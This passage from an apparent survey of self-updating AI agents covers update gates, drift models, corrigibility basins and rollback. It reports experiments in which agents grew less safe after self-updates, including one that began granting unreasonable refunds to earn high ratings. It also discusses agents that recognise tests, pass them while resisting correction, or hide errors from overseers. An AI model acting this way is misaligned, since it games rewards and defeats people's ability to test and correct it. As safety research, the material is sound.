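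They also found that a gate can stall while good candidates are available. In an experiment with data-science programming problems, three methods produced 288 proposals, and the gate, which used 48 validation tasks in each of four settings, approved two. Repeated tests later suggested that between 26% and 39% of the proposals, depending on the method, met the target for improvement, although these estimates were very uncertain. For one rejected update, the estimated gain from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower end of the estimate was 3.8, below the 5 that the gate required. Further runs raised the lower end to 5.5.

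Even perfect information about an update may not be enough for a gate to predict what the update will lead to. Cai and colleagues prove this in Proposition 22, with an example of four equally common tasks. Version 0 solves only the fourth task. An update produces version 1, which also solves the first task, so the score rises from 25% to 50%. The agent then proposes another edit to its code. In one case, this edit lets it solve the second task too, and the score rises to 75%. In the other, neither this edit nor any later one has an effect.

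Both cases have the same model, initial agent, first proposal, test results and version 1, so nothing the gate could measure at the first update would distinguish them. The proof allows any relationship between code and behaviour, so a developer who understands the code might be able to predict more. The example applies equally to risk, because the evidence about the first update would be the same if the second edit were harmful instead of useless.

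### What the gate certifies

These methods limit errors about whatever score the gate uses, which in most of the experiments measures task performance. Gao and colleagues used question answering and programs that passed tests, Wu and colleagues used accuracy, and Cai and colleagues used solved programming problems. Scrivens tested for safety, but narrowly. In one experiment on a small language model, a version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the original value.

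An error budget covers only mistakes due to chance. If the score doesn't measure whether an agent deceives its users, 1,000 certificates based on that score won't cover deception, and more test cases won't help. This is one way a measured score can rise while the true score falls. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for errors cannot repair a badly chosen objective, and that their theorem does not limit rare catastrophic losses. Cai and colleagues can extend their guarantees from reward to the actual benefit for users only if someone can limit the difference between the two.

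The same mathematics would work for a test of alignment if people could score each case reliably. Suppose developers want to certify that an agent reveals private data in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. Under the 5% schedule, they need about 36,900 test conversations without a violation for the first candidate and 168,100 for the thousandth. The test conversations also have to represent real use, which they wouldn't if the agent recognised tests and behaved differently in them.

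The mix of tasks in real use also changes, sometimes because of the updates themselves, so Cai and colleagues subtract every shift in the mix from the guaranteed gain, including shifts at steps where the gate accepts nothing. Suppose an agent accepts 20 updates in 100 steps, each with a guaranteed gain of one point, while 0.2% of the task mix changes at every step. The shifts add up to 20 points, so the guaranteed gain over the whole series is zero, even if every accepted update improved performance on the tasks at the time.

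## Drift, stability and convergence

An error budget counts a gate's mistakes but doesn't account for later updates, which may correct those mistakes, leave them unchanged or make them worse. An agent can go through any number of imperfect updates and stay close to its reference standard if updates tend to correct mistakes, but one small error at the start may take it far away if they tend to magnify them. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of anything that changes step by step according to a rule, provides exact terms for these possibilities.

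### Terms from dynamical systems

In a self-updating agent, the update procedure is the rule that changes the agent's state. Let d(t) be the distance between version t and the reference standard, where 0 means the version meets the standard. For the clinics' assistant, d(t) could be the share of stored questions on which version t departs from the medical board's rules. Version 50 referred 38 in every 100 patients it should have answered, so d(50) = 0.38.

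If the environment stays the same, four terms describe what can happen:

- A fixed point is a state that the update procedure leaves unchanged.
- A fixed point is stable if an agent that starts close enough to it remains as close as anyone cares to require. It is asymptotically stable if the agent also returns to it in the long run.
- The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which the agent approaches it.
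- A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else, and never higher after an update than before it.

A marble at the bottom of a bowl is asymptotically stable, because it rolls back after a push. On a level table it is stable but not asymptotically stable, because it stays where the push leaves it. On top of an upturned bowl it is unstable.

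The marble's height above the bottom of the bowl acts as a Lyapunov function. Finding such a function for an agent makes it possible to prove stability without predicting the sequence of versions. If the function's value falls by at least a fixed proportion at each update, the agent returns to the fixed point. Without a minimum proportion, the value could keep falling forever and still level off above zero.

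A fixed point can be far from the reference standard. An agent that refuses all changes is at a fixed point whatever its goals are, so convergence shows only that an agent has stopped changing.

### One recursion with three outcomes

A simple model of drift has two constants:

d(t+1) ≤ κ × d(t) + ε

Here κ (kappa) is the proportion of the existing distance that can survive an update, and ε is the most that an update can add. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

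d(t) ≤ κ^t × d(0) + ε × (1 + κ + κ² + … + κ^(t−1))

Suppose version 0 meets the standard exactly and each update can add an error of 0.01. The largest possible distance is then:

| Updates | κ = 0.9 | κ = 1 | κ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.093 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | just under 0.1 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

With κ = 0.9, each update removes a tenth of the existing distance. At a distance of 0.1, it removes 0.01, which cancels the new error, so an agent that starts within 0.1 never drifts past it. An agent that starts further away moves closer with every update until it is near 0.1.

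With κ = 1, updates don't correct earlier errors, so the errors add up, as with the gate that lets 1% of answers change each time. With κ = 1.1, earlier errors can add to later ones and the bound grows exponentially, as in the worst case that Tětek and colleagues constructed for imperfect self-modifying agents. If d is a share of answers, it cannot exceed 1, so from the 26th update the bound no longer guarantees anything, though the agent may still behave well.

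The model also covers a changing standard. If the medical board changes its rules by 0.01 per update, that change is part of ε, and an agent with κ = 0.9 may trail the rules by a further 0.1.

### The basin of attraction around corrigibility

An agent that protects its own goals has κ = 1 at best, because it wants successors that share its preferences, including any mistakes in them. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's observation that if an agent inherits a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will probably persist, or grow if later agents also fail to pass on their values correctly.

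In *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He argues that such an agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so it has a reason to help reduce its own errors, which would bring κ below 1.

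Stated precisely, the claim is that κ is below 1 for all agents within some distance r of the overseer's preferences. An agent that starts in this region stays there if

κ × r + ε ≤ r

With κ = 0.9 and r = 0.3, this holds as long as no update adds more than 0.03. "The distance is at most r" is then an invariant, so version 0 can be imperfect as long as it starts in the region. But one large error can carry an agent out of the region. For example, an update with an error of 0.25 can move an agent from a distance of 0.1 to 0.34, where κ is not guaranteed to be below 1. Christiano allowed for this when he compared a series of corrigible systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who stay on course unless they jump to a different part of the landscape.

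The argument depends on what moves the agent closer to the standard. An agent that merely permits corrections gets closer only when somebody notices an error and knows how to fix it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a December 2025 essay, objects that developers will quickly fix every problem they can detect and then have nothing left to work on, while the most serious problems remain.

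The essay compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will find leaks and bad handling, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. An AI faces the equivalent of the storm once it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Developers lack a comparable theory of how training affects behaviour in conditions so different from their tests. When they train an AI on examples of a fault, the fault disappears from their tests, but they cannot tell whether they have removed its cause.

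The recursion shows how much a few undetectable errors could matter. Suppose no one can detect a tenth of each new error. The detectable part still has κ = 0.9 and settles at 0.09, so tests would show a stable agent throughout. The undetectable part has κ = 1 and grows by 0.001 per update, reaching 0.1 after 100 updates and 1 after 1,000.

The essay considers several replies. Better tools for examining a model's internal workings could expose some hidden errors, and the essay accepts that every problem caught this way improves the odds. Developers could also introduce the new conditions slowly and correct the agent as they go, but the essay argues that a highly capable agent that no longer wanted correction could recognise the tests and pass them. An honest agent would not solve the problem either, because it too would have to guess how it will change under conditions it has never met.

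The essay concludes that this path is almost certain to fail, but it bases that estimate on imagining flaws that could pass every test, and it admits that this method may overstate the risk. The stronger objection is to the mechanism, since Christiano's argument gives a reason for κ to be below 1 only for errors that the agent or its overseer can find.

Another difficulty is that an agent can depart from its overseer's preferences in many ways, and κ has to be below 1 for all of them, because a single uncorrected kind of error eventually dominates the total. A defender can reply that the overseer wants every departure corrected, so one disposition to help with corrections covers them all. The agent may also change the overseer's preferences, as when a system led Bob to believe in conspiracy theories. An agent that faithfully follows the new preferences gets closer to what its overseer wants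 now, but not to what the overseer wanted originally.

### Goertzel's metagoals

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes that the agent itself should keep its goals from drifting, using metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. Goertzel doubts that outside controls will work on systems at or above human level. He expects the parts of such a system that can change to get around the parts that cannot, and expects the system to persuade or bribe people into altering supposedly fixed components.

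His metagoals for goal stability rely on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that produces the next state. F is a contraction if there is a constant c below 1 such that, for all states x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between the two states. The theorem states that F then has exactly one fixed point and that repeated updates approach it from any starting state. The size of each change is at most c times that of the change before, so the changes have a finite sum and the sequence settles down. There can't be two fixed points, because an update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. For example, the rule F(x) = 0.9x + 0.01 leads to 0.1 whether x starts at 0 or at 1.

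To apply the theorem to an agent, one has to assume that:

- there is a meaningful measure of distance between states, and the set of states has no gaps, so that a sequence that settles down has a state to settle on
- the same rule F applies at every step, although the environment and the update procedure may both change
- one constant c below 1 works for every pair of states, including states that nobody has examined

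Goertzel relaxes some of these conditions by requiring contraction only on average and by letting the agent's metagoal and measure of distance also change gradually. He describes his proofs as rough sketches. He hopes that metagoals will strongly influence how a system develops, but he does not expect absolute guarantees.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee that an agent will keep its original goals. Every starting state leads to the same fixed point, so a kind agent and a cruel one that follow the same F end up with the same goals. Developers would have to know where the fixed point is and whether it is acceptable.

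In Goertzel's model, x is a probability distribution over agent states rather than a single state, which weakens the guarantee further. For example, if an agent tosses a coin at each update to choose between two goals, its distribution is half and half after every toss, so the update rule is a perfect contraction even though the agent's goal keeps changing.

Moderated goal evolution, Goertzel's looser alternative, limits only the pace at which goals change. Small changes can still add up, so he combines the limit with a fixed-point theorem, either the contraction theorem or Schauder's theorem. Schauder's theorem guarantees that a continuous rule has at least one fixed point if it keeps states within a suitable bounded set, but it does not guarantee that the agent will approach one. For example, when a disc turns by ten degrees at each step, its centre is a fixed point, but every other point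 circles forever. An agent relying on this theorem would have to search for an approximate fixed point, a state that the rule barely moves, and then steer towards it.

Goertzel also suggests a hybrid in which an agent lets its goals evolve when conditions allow and reverts to keeping them stable when too much is uncertain.

### Random drift and drift under selection

The recursion uses ε for the worst case, in which every error pushes the agent in the same direction. Independent random errors partly cancel out. If each is typically 0.01 and nothing corrects them, the typical distance after t updates is 0.01 × √t, which is 0.1 after 100 updates and 1 after 10,000.

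A gate that selects updates by their score can turn random variation into steady movement. Suppose the proposer offers ten candidates each time, and each changes the agent's caution by a random amount, typically 0.01. On average, the candidates leave caution as it was. But caution costs some points on the test, so that score and caution have a correlation of −0.3. The best of ten random scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so each accepted update lowers caution by about

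0.3 × 1.54 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0046

After 100 updates, the agent has lost about 0.46, even though no proposer was trying to make it reckless. Without selection, the typical change is 0.1 in either direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that repeatedly preferring locally successful updates in this way could cause drift, but they do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

### SAHOO's goal drift index

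In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure distance from the starting point directly. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, attempt each task and then revise its answer for up to 20 cycles, guided by prompts that pointed out faults, while its weights stayed the same. The 189 tasks were split equally among programming, mathematics and truthfully answering questions that invite common misconceptions.

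The goal drift index compares each answer with the first one:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term measures a kind of change. For example, "structure" covers length and formatting, and "distribution" compares the recent answers as a group with the initial ones. The system stops revising if the index exceeds 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues set this threshold and the weights using 18 tasks with three cycles each.

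The index rose at first, levelled off within three to five cycles and averaged 0.335. Quality scores rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The truthfulness tasks also produced 170 violations of the rules that answers had to follow, more than half of them fabrications. Straight lines fitted to the index had an average slope of 0.0509, and the index trended upwards in 68 tasks and was flat or falling in 121. If that slope is per cycle, it can't have lasted for all 20 cycles, because it would have added about 1 to the index.

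These figures are weak evidence about alignment. The index rises when an answer improves, because correcting a faulty program changes its meaning and structure, but it stays at zero when a wrong answer never changes. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot detect a fault in the baseline. They also expect that drift would be much higher without monitoring, but they did not test this by running the same tasks unmonitored. The convergence rate is unclear too, as the paper gives both 91.5% and 27.5%.

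### Experiments on safety after many updates

Other researchers have tested how self-updating agents respond to harmful requests and dangerous situations. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, coined the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They examined several existing systems:

| System | What it updates | Length of run | Measurements | Result |
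|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | weights | full training run | before and after | unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% |
| Absolute-Zero | weights | 200 training steps | every 10 steps | safe responses declined gradually |
| SE-Agent | memory | 3 rounds | before and after | refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| AgentNet | memory | 100 rounds | every 10 rounds | safety collapsed at round 60 |
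| AFlow | workflow | 20 rounds | before and after | refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

SEAgent, the computer-operating agent, trains on tasks chosen to match its current ability. The rise of nearly 16 percentage points is based on 140 test cases, so its margin of error is about 12 points. The changes differed by type of risk. Unsafe completions involving phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while those involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Each type had about 14 cases, so the figures for individual types are very uncertain.

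Absolute-Zero is a method in which a language model writes coding problems and trains on its own solutions. Four models trained this way all became less safe on every safety benchmark that Shao and colleagues used, by 2.7 to 11.6 points on the three general ones. None of the training problems asked for anything harmful.

The AgentNet run simulated a customer service agent that remembers how users rated its actions. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a route to good ratings. The change was abrupt and followed a single incident, whereas Absolute-Zero declined gradually. A smooth recursion is a poor model of such a jump. The jump's exact size is uncertain because the test had only ten questions.

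Selection for reward is easiest to see in AFlow, which searches for the arrangement of model calls that scores best on programming tasks. The winning arrangement produced three solutions and combined them, favouring the more detailed ones. That helps with ordinary programming, but when someone asks for malicious code, the most detailed solution is often the most harmful. Attempts to reverse the damage in these systems were only partly successful.

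Harmless experience can also reduce safety without any competition between updates. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. The agents stored lessons from these tasks and retrieved the three most relevant ones for each new task, while the models' weights stayed fixed. Zhao and colleagues then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests.

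In tests of seven language models on three benchmarks, the rate rose in all 21 comparisons. On harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 21 rising would have been about one in two million. The comparisons are not independent, because they share tasks and methods, but random drift is still an unlikely explanation.

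The lessons themselves seem to be responsible. In one example, an agent had to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. It retrieved advice to focus on the objects needed for the task and to find an object before using it. The advice is sensible, but it covers only how to complete tasks, not when to refuse them. To test whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. In this test, GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe.

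When the agents updated their memories as they worked, the rate of harmful actions rose early and then mostly levelled off. No model returned to its initial rate. In the longest run, over 800 updates with Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

Zhao and colleagues also added experience from 50 harmful tasks. Memories of refusing these tasks largely prevented the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. The memories counteracted the drift by making the agents more likely to refuse in general, rather than better at judging which tasks to refuse.

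*SEABench* (2026) likewise found that, across 720 tests, agents that had updated themselves completed more tasks than agents that had not (47.2% compared with 35.7%) but had significantly more safety failures. The benchmark is designed to find situations in which pressure to satisfy users leads to later failures, so the results show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

### Whether these runs are long enough to estimate κ

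*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracked safety over extended evolution. Researchers now have runs of 100 to 800 updates, but these still do not determine κ.

A measurement before and after a run, as with SEAgent, cannot separate κ from ε. Suppose an agent starts at a distance of 0 and is at 0.10 after ten updates. At least three pairs of constants fit:

| κ | ε | Later course if both stay constant |
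|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0154 | levels off at about 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | reaches 1 after 100 updates |
| 1.1 | 0.0063 | would pass 1 at the 30th update |

Intermediate measurements help distinguish values of κ only if they are precise enough. Suppose the share of unsafe responses rises by five percentage points over 200 steps, about as much as in one of the Absolute-Zero models. At step 100, the rise would be 3.7 points if κ were 0.99, 2.5 if it were 1, and 1.4 if it were 1.01. Each measurement in that experiment used 400 test questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points. Using the same questions each time cancels some of this error, but probably not enough to distinguish these three cases.

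In principle, the 800-update run is long enough for the curve to flatten visibly, because an agent with κ = 0.99 would be 95% of the way to its final level after about 300 updates. But the whole change was only about three points, which is less than the margin of error of about four points for each measurement on the 657-case test.

A plateau would not show that κ is below 1 either. The distance levels off if corrections balance new errors, which requires κ below 1, but it also levels off if updates stop having much effect, even if nothing corrects the old errors. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, an agent reads only three lessons per task however many it has stored, which may limit the lessons' influence. In SAHOO, the model may have stopped changing its answers.

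A better experiment would disturb the agent deliberately. Researchers could start two copies at different distances from the standard, give both the same tasks and update procedure, and see whether the gap closes. If a gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.18 after one update, κ is about 0.9 in that region. They would need to repeat this many times to average out chance, and at several distances to find the edge of any basin. To identify the effect of selection, they could let one group of copies accept updates by score and another accept them at random. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran such experiments.

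Even a precise estimate of κ would apply only to the agent versions and conditions tested. As an agent becomes more capable, it may get better at finding its own errors, which would lower κ, or at hiding them from its overseers, which would raise it.

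## Changes that cannot be undone

If κ is below 1, an agent can keep making errors and still stay near its reference standard. This assumes that its changes can always be undone. A single irreversible change breaks that assumption, so even a very small chance of one at each update matters over a long series of updates.

A change can be permanent for several reasons. If the payment company's coding agent overwrites its only memory file and nobody kept a copy, the old state cannot be restored. In other cases, people could restore the old state but never do. The company might have a perfect backup of version 40 but leave it unused because nobody notices that version 300 is worse, or because version 300 decides when to install backups. The company can still satisfy AG EF correctable, which requires only a possible way back. Finally, some effects on the world remain even after the agent is fully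 restored, as when it has published a customer database.

A system shows hysteresis if its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions, so removing a cause does not fully remove its effect. For example, a steel needle stroked with a magnet stays magnetic after the magnet is taken away. Heating the needle removes the magnetism, so a change that shows hysteresis can sometimes be undone. By contrast, no later update can take an agent out of an absorbing state. A set of states can also be absorbing, in which case the agent may keep changing but never leaves the set. In a group of agents, this can happen when one type takes over the whole population. Absorbing sets are not always bad. Every invariant describes one, because an agent that has the invariant property never loses it.

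### The expected time until lock-in

In a simple model, an agent is aligned, drifted or locked. At each update, an aligned agent has a 2% chance of drifting. A drifted agent has a 50% chance of becoming aligned again and a 1% chance of becoming locked, and otherwise stays drifted. A locked agent stays locked through all later updates.

Let a be the expected number of updates until lock-in for an aligned agent, and d the same for a drifted one. Each is one update plus the average of what remains afterwards:

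a = 1 + 0.98a + 0.02d

d = 1 + 0.50a + 0.49d

The first equation gives a = 50 + d. Putting this into the second gives d = 2,600, so a = 2,650.

Counting episodes of drift gives the same result. On average, 50 episodes end in repair for every one that ends in lock-in, so the agent goes through about 51 episodes. It is aligned for an average of 50 updates before each episode, which makes 2,550 aligned updates. It also spends an average of 100 updates drifted, because each drifted update has a 1% chance of ending in lock-in. Before lock-in, the agent is aligned about 96% of the time.

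| Model | Expected updates until lock-in | Share of that time aligned |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,650 | 96% |
| Chance of repair halved to 25% | 1,400 | 93% |
| No repair | 150 | 33% |
| Chance of drift halved to 1% | 5,200 | 98% |
| Chance of lock-in halved to 0.5% | 5,250 | 96% |

Halving the chance of repair nearly halves the expected time to lock-in but lowers the share of time the agent is aligned by only three percentage points, so an evaluation that reports average alignment would show little change. Briefly watching a single agent would not help much either, because fewer than 4% of these agents lock in within their first 100 updates. About 31% do so within 1,000 updates, and half by about update 1,840.

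In the model, the probabilities never change and depend only on the current state. With hysteresis, a long episode of drift would probably be harder to repair than a short one, which would make lock-in happen sooner. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real agent, but several experiments have tested how completely a repair works.

### Restoring only part of an agent

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether an agent returns to its old behaviour when people restore its original self-description, a text it reads before every task. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The original description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, while an edited version told it to be decisive and leave out most caveats. While the edited version was in force, the agent received messages from users who wanted speed and confidence, and it could store these messages in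 memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

The agent had to advise on five difficult decisions, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a customer's system. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7:

| Condition | Decisive style | Fit with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
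| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The hysteresis ratio is the part of the shift that remains after restoration, divided by the whole shift:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

A ratio of 0 would mean a full return to the original behaviour, and a ratio of 1 would mean that restoring the description had no effect.

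The exact figure means little with only five tasks, one family of models and a model as judge. The memories could also include direct requests, such as one to remember that speed mattered more to this team than completeness. An agent that follows such a request is partly doing its job, so the ratio may reflect obedience to users as well as lingering effects of the edit. The change also wasn't permanent, because a model that keeps nothing between calls would receive exactly its original input if the memories were also deleted.

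Tallam ran a second test with 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. This time the memories were 50 neutral technical questions and answers, and the ratio measured how far the meaning of an answer had moved from the original agent's. The ratio was 0.78 for one model and 0.80 for the other. However, GPT-4o mini's answers were about as far from the original after restoration (0.149) as with the edited description and no memories (0.153). Adding almost any text to a model's input may change its answers this much, and Tallam accepts that the test cannot separate this effect from a residue of the edit.

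The experiments illustrate a practical problem. An agent's self-description is easy to read, compare and restore, so people may assume that restoring it restores the agent. Memories formed in the meantime are harder to interpret, and changes to weights are harder still. Tallam describes a ratchet, in which an early edit gets harder to undo as its effects spread to other parts of the agent. Reviews should therefore be frequent enough to keep up with changes in the deepest part of the agent that is changing.

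Better records make a full restoration easier. *ChronoMem* (2026) restores a complete earlier version of an agent's memory, and compares this with instructing the agent to act as if the later entries did not exist. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes logging every change to an agent's rules and prompts so that people can replay a run as it was before the change, but does not test the idea on an agent that improves itself.

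### Repairing weights by further training

After a bad update, developers who saved the model's old weights can restore them exactly, but they would lose everything the model has learned since, so they may prefer to remove the fault with further training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They trained GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. Such training also makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the model on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

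The harmful answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions. But when a prompt told the model to format its answers like the code from the first training, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. The original model gave no such answers. The remaining rate is small, but a developer who tested the model only on the usual questions would have concluded that the repair was complete.

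More encouragingly, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct examples could suppress emergent misalignment, even if they came from a different field than the bad ones. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first showed a similarly quick repair, but most of it depended on the length of the training responses. When response lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This counts against lock-in, but it also means that a repaired model can become misaligned again.

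A model's history can also make repair easier. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model that has had alignment training before regains its safe behaviour much faster when it is aligned again, even if other training has weakened it in between.

### When self-improvement weakens later learning

All these repairs rely on the agent's ability to learn from new examples, which an update might damage. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses learning theory to analyse how an agent could damage its own ability to learn while improving its present score.

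A learner's hypothesis class is the set of all rules it could end up with. Theorists measure the capacity of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes above some cut-off, otherwise no" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number either way, but they can never label the lower of two numbers yes and the higher no.

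If a class of rules can fit every possible labelling of the training examples, a perfect fit is no evidence that the chosen rule will be right on new cases. A rule's error rate on new cases can differ from its error rate on m training examples by about √(K/m), ignoring constants, where K is the VC dimension of the class. With 10,000 examples, this margin is 0.1 if K is 100, but 1 if K is 10,000, which allows any error rate on new cases.

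An agent has a reason to enlarge its hypothesis class, because a larger class that contains the old one fits the present data at least as well. Wang and colleagues consider an agent that accepts any edit it can prove will immediately raise its utility. They assume that its utility increases with fit and, slightly, with capacity, and that there is always an edit that enlarges the class and fits all the current data. The agent then keeps accepting such edits, and the VC dimension of its class grows without limit.

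A boundary theorem states that a self-modifying agent keeps the guarantee that it can learn from any source of data if and only if a single fixed number bounds the VC dimension of every hypothesis class it can reach. One sample size is then large enough for every version the agent could become. Without that bound, any sample size is too small for some reachable version, even if each version has a finite VC dimension.

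The proposed remedy is a gate that accepts an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and the new class stays below a capacity limit that depends on the amount of training data. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least a chosen amount, which limits the number of edits the gate can accept, as with the guaranteed gains of Cai and colleagues. This guarantee covers every rule within the capacity limit at once, so it does not have to be divided among the updates as an error budget does. In a small simulation, an agent with the capacity limit ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one without it.

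Modern neural networks often do well on new cases even though their capacity far exceeds what such guarantees allow, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of enlargements, but their evidence comes from small experiments.

They also write that uncontrolled growth can irreversibly lock in poor performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, since the agent could shrink its class again or its developers could restore an earlier version. But an agent that judges edits by how well it fits the training data would never choose to shrink its class, because a smaller class cannot fit those data better. The earlier state would then be recovered only if someone else intervened.

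*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) extends the argument to human correction. Corrections are data too, and there are usually few of them. Suppose the clinics' medical board sends the assistant 12 sample questions about medicines for children and tells it to refer such questions to a doctor. An agent with enough capacity can memorise these 12 cases and go on answering every other question about children's medicines. It would pass a test on the 12 questions without having learned the rule.

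Wang and colleagues call an agent "teachable" if it can still learn general lessons from correction after any series of permitted updates. Developers could test this by giving each version of the agent a fixed batch of corrections and measuring the effect on cases outside the batch. They could also keep a "plasticity reserve", a part of the model that ordinary training for performance cannot use up. Wang and colleagues concede that the reserve would reduce performance somewhat.

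Their experiment gives the argument only slight support. They trained one classifier up to a preset limit and another well past it. Both classified about 92% of ordinary cases correctly, but the same batch of corrections raised accuracy on held-out cases by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. This difference is much smaller than the reported variation in either figure. Both classifiers were also the same type of model, so the experiment varied the amount of training rather than the size of the hypothesis class.

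### Requiring a way back before accepting an update

A gate can require evidence that people will be able to undo an update. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for agents that edit their own harness. Undoing a change often requires information that the change destroys. For example, if an update raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new state doesn't show that the old value was 30. If there was no limit before, undoing the update means deleting the setting.

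Each update therefore comes with one program that records the relevant old values and another that uses them to reverse the change. The gate applies the update in many starting states, reverses it, and checks whether the agent is back in its starting state. To pass, the reversal has to work in at least 19 of 20 states in each of two hidden sets.

In the main experiment, a language model proposed one update for each of 600 tasks. Of the 600 updates, 478 did what the task required, but 197 of those (41%) failed the reversal test. A gate that checked only performance would have accepted all 197.

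When the model tried to fix its reversal programs with feedback from the tests, it failed in all 197 cases, mainly because of the limited commands available to it. They could not, for example, restore the order of a chain of filters. Even a reference program with privileged information could reverse only 48 of the updates with those commands. With a richer set, the model fixed 180, so most of these changes had seemed irreversible only because the system lacked suitable commands for undoing them. The updates themselves stayed the same, so the agent lost no performance.

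A stricter test also rejects some reversals that work. Sah and colleagues made the test stricter on 300 new tasks by increasing the number of practice states from 2 to 20. The share of reversals that wrongly passed fell from 16.8% to zero, but the share of successful repairs also fell, from 49.7% to 35.0%.

A simpler method is to save a copy before each update. Sah and colleagues compared the methods in cases where people want to undo one update but keep a later one:

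| Method | Later update changes another part | Later update changes the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Copy of only what the update touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the whole harness always fails here because it also erases the later update. Restoring the smaller copy worked in every case where EvoUndo did, and in others, so it is the better choice for anything that can be copied and put back. EvoUndo is meant for changes that cannot be reversed this way, but these experiments do not show that it does better on them.

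An update is harder to undo when later updates depend on it. If the payment company removed the test runner that its gate had come to use, it would also have to restore the old gate and reconsider every update the new gate had accepted.

### What a rollback leaves in place

EvoUndo restores the agent's harness and does not model anything outside it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's context, which people can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which they can restore only in part. They sort actions into four classes:

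| Class | What people can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | nothing to undo | reading a file |
| Reversible | undo it exactly | creating a file |
| Compensable | make amends at a cost | sending a wrong email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | neither undo it nor make adequate amends | deleting data that has no backup |

Zhai and colleagues study users who change their instructions during a task, but the classes apply equally to an update that turns out to be bad. Once the agent has sent the wrong email, even skilled planning cannot avoid the work of correcting it. People can reduce that work only by changing the tools or the order of steps, for example by holding payments for a day before they become final.

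An update can be fully reversible and still have irreversible consequences. A line in a memory file is easy to delete, but if it leads the agent to make wrong payments, the damage depends on how long the line was there and what the agent could do in that time. To repair the damage, people also need to know which actions resulted from the line. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's outside commitments should remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them. Rollback was the rarest capability across the 435 works it reviewed.

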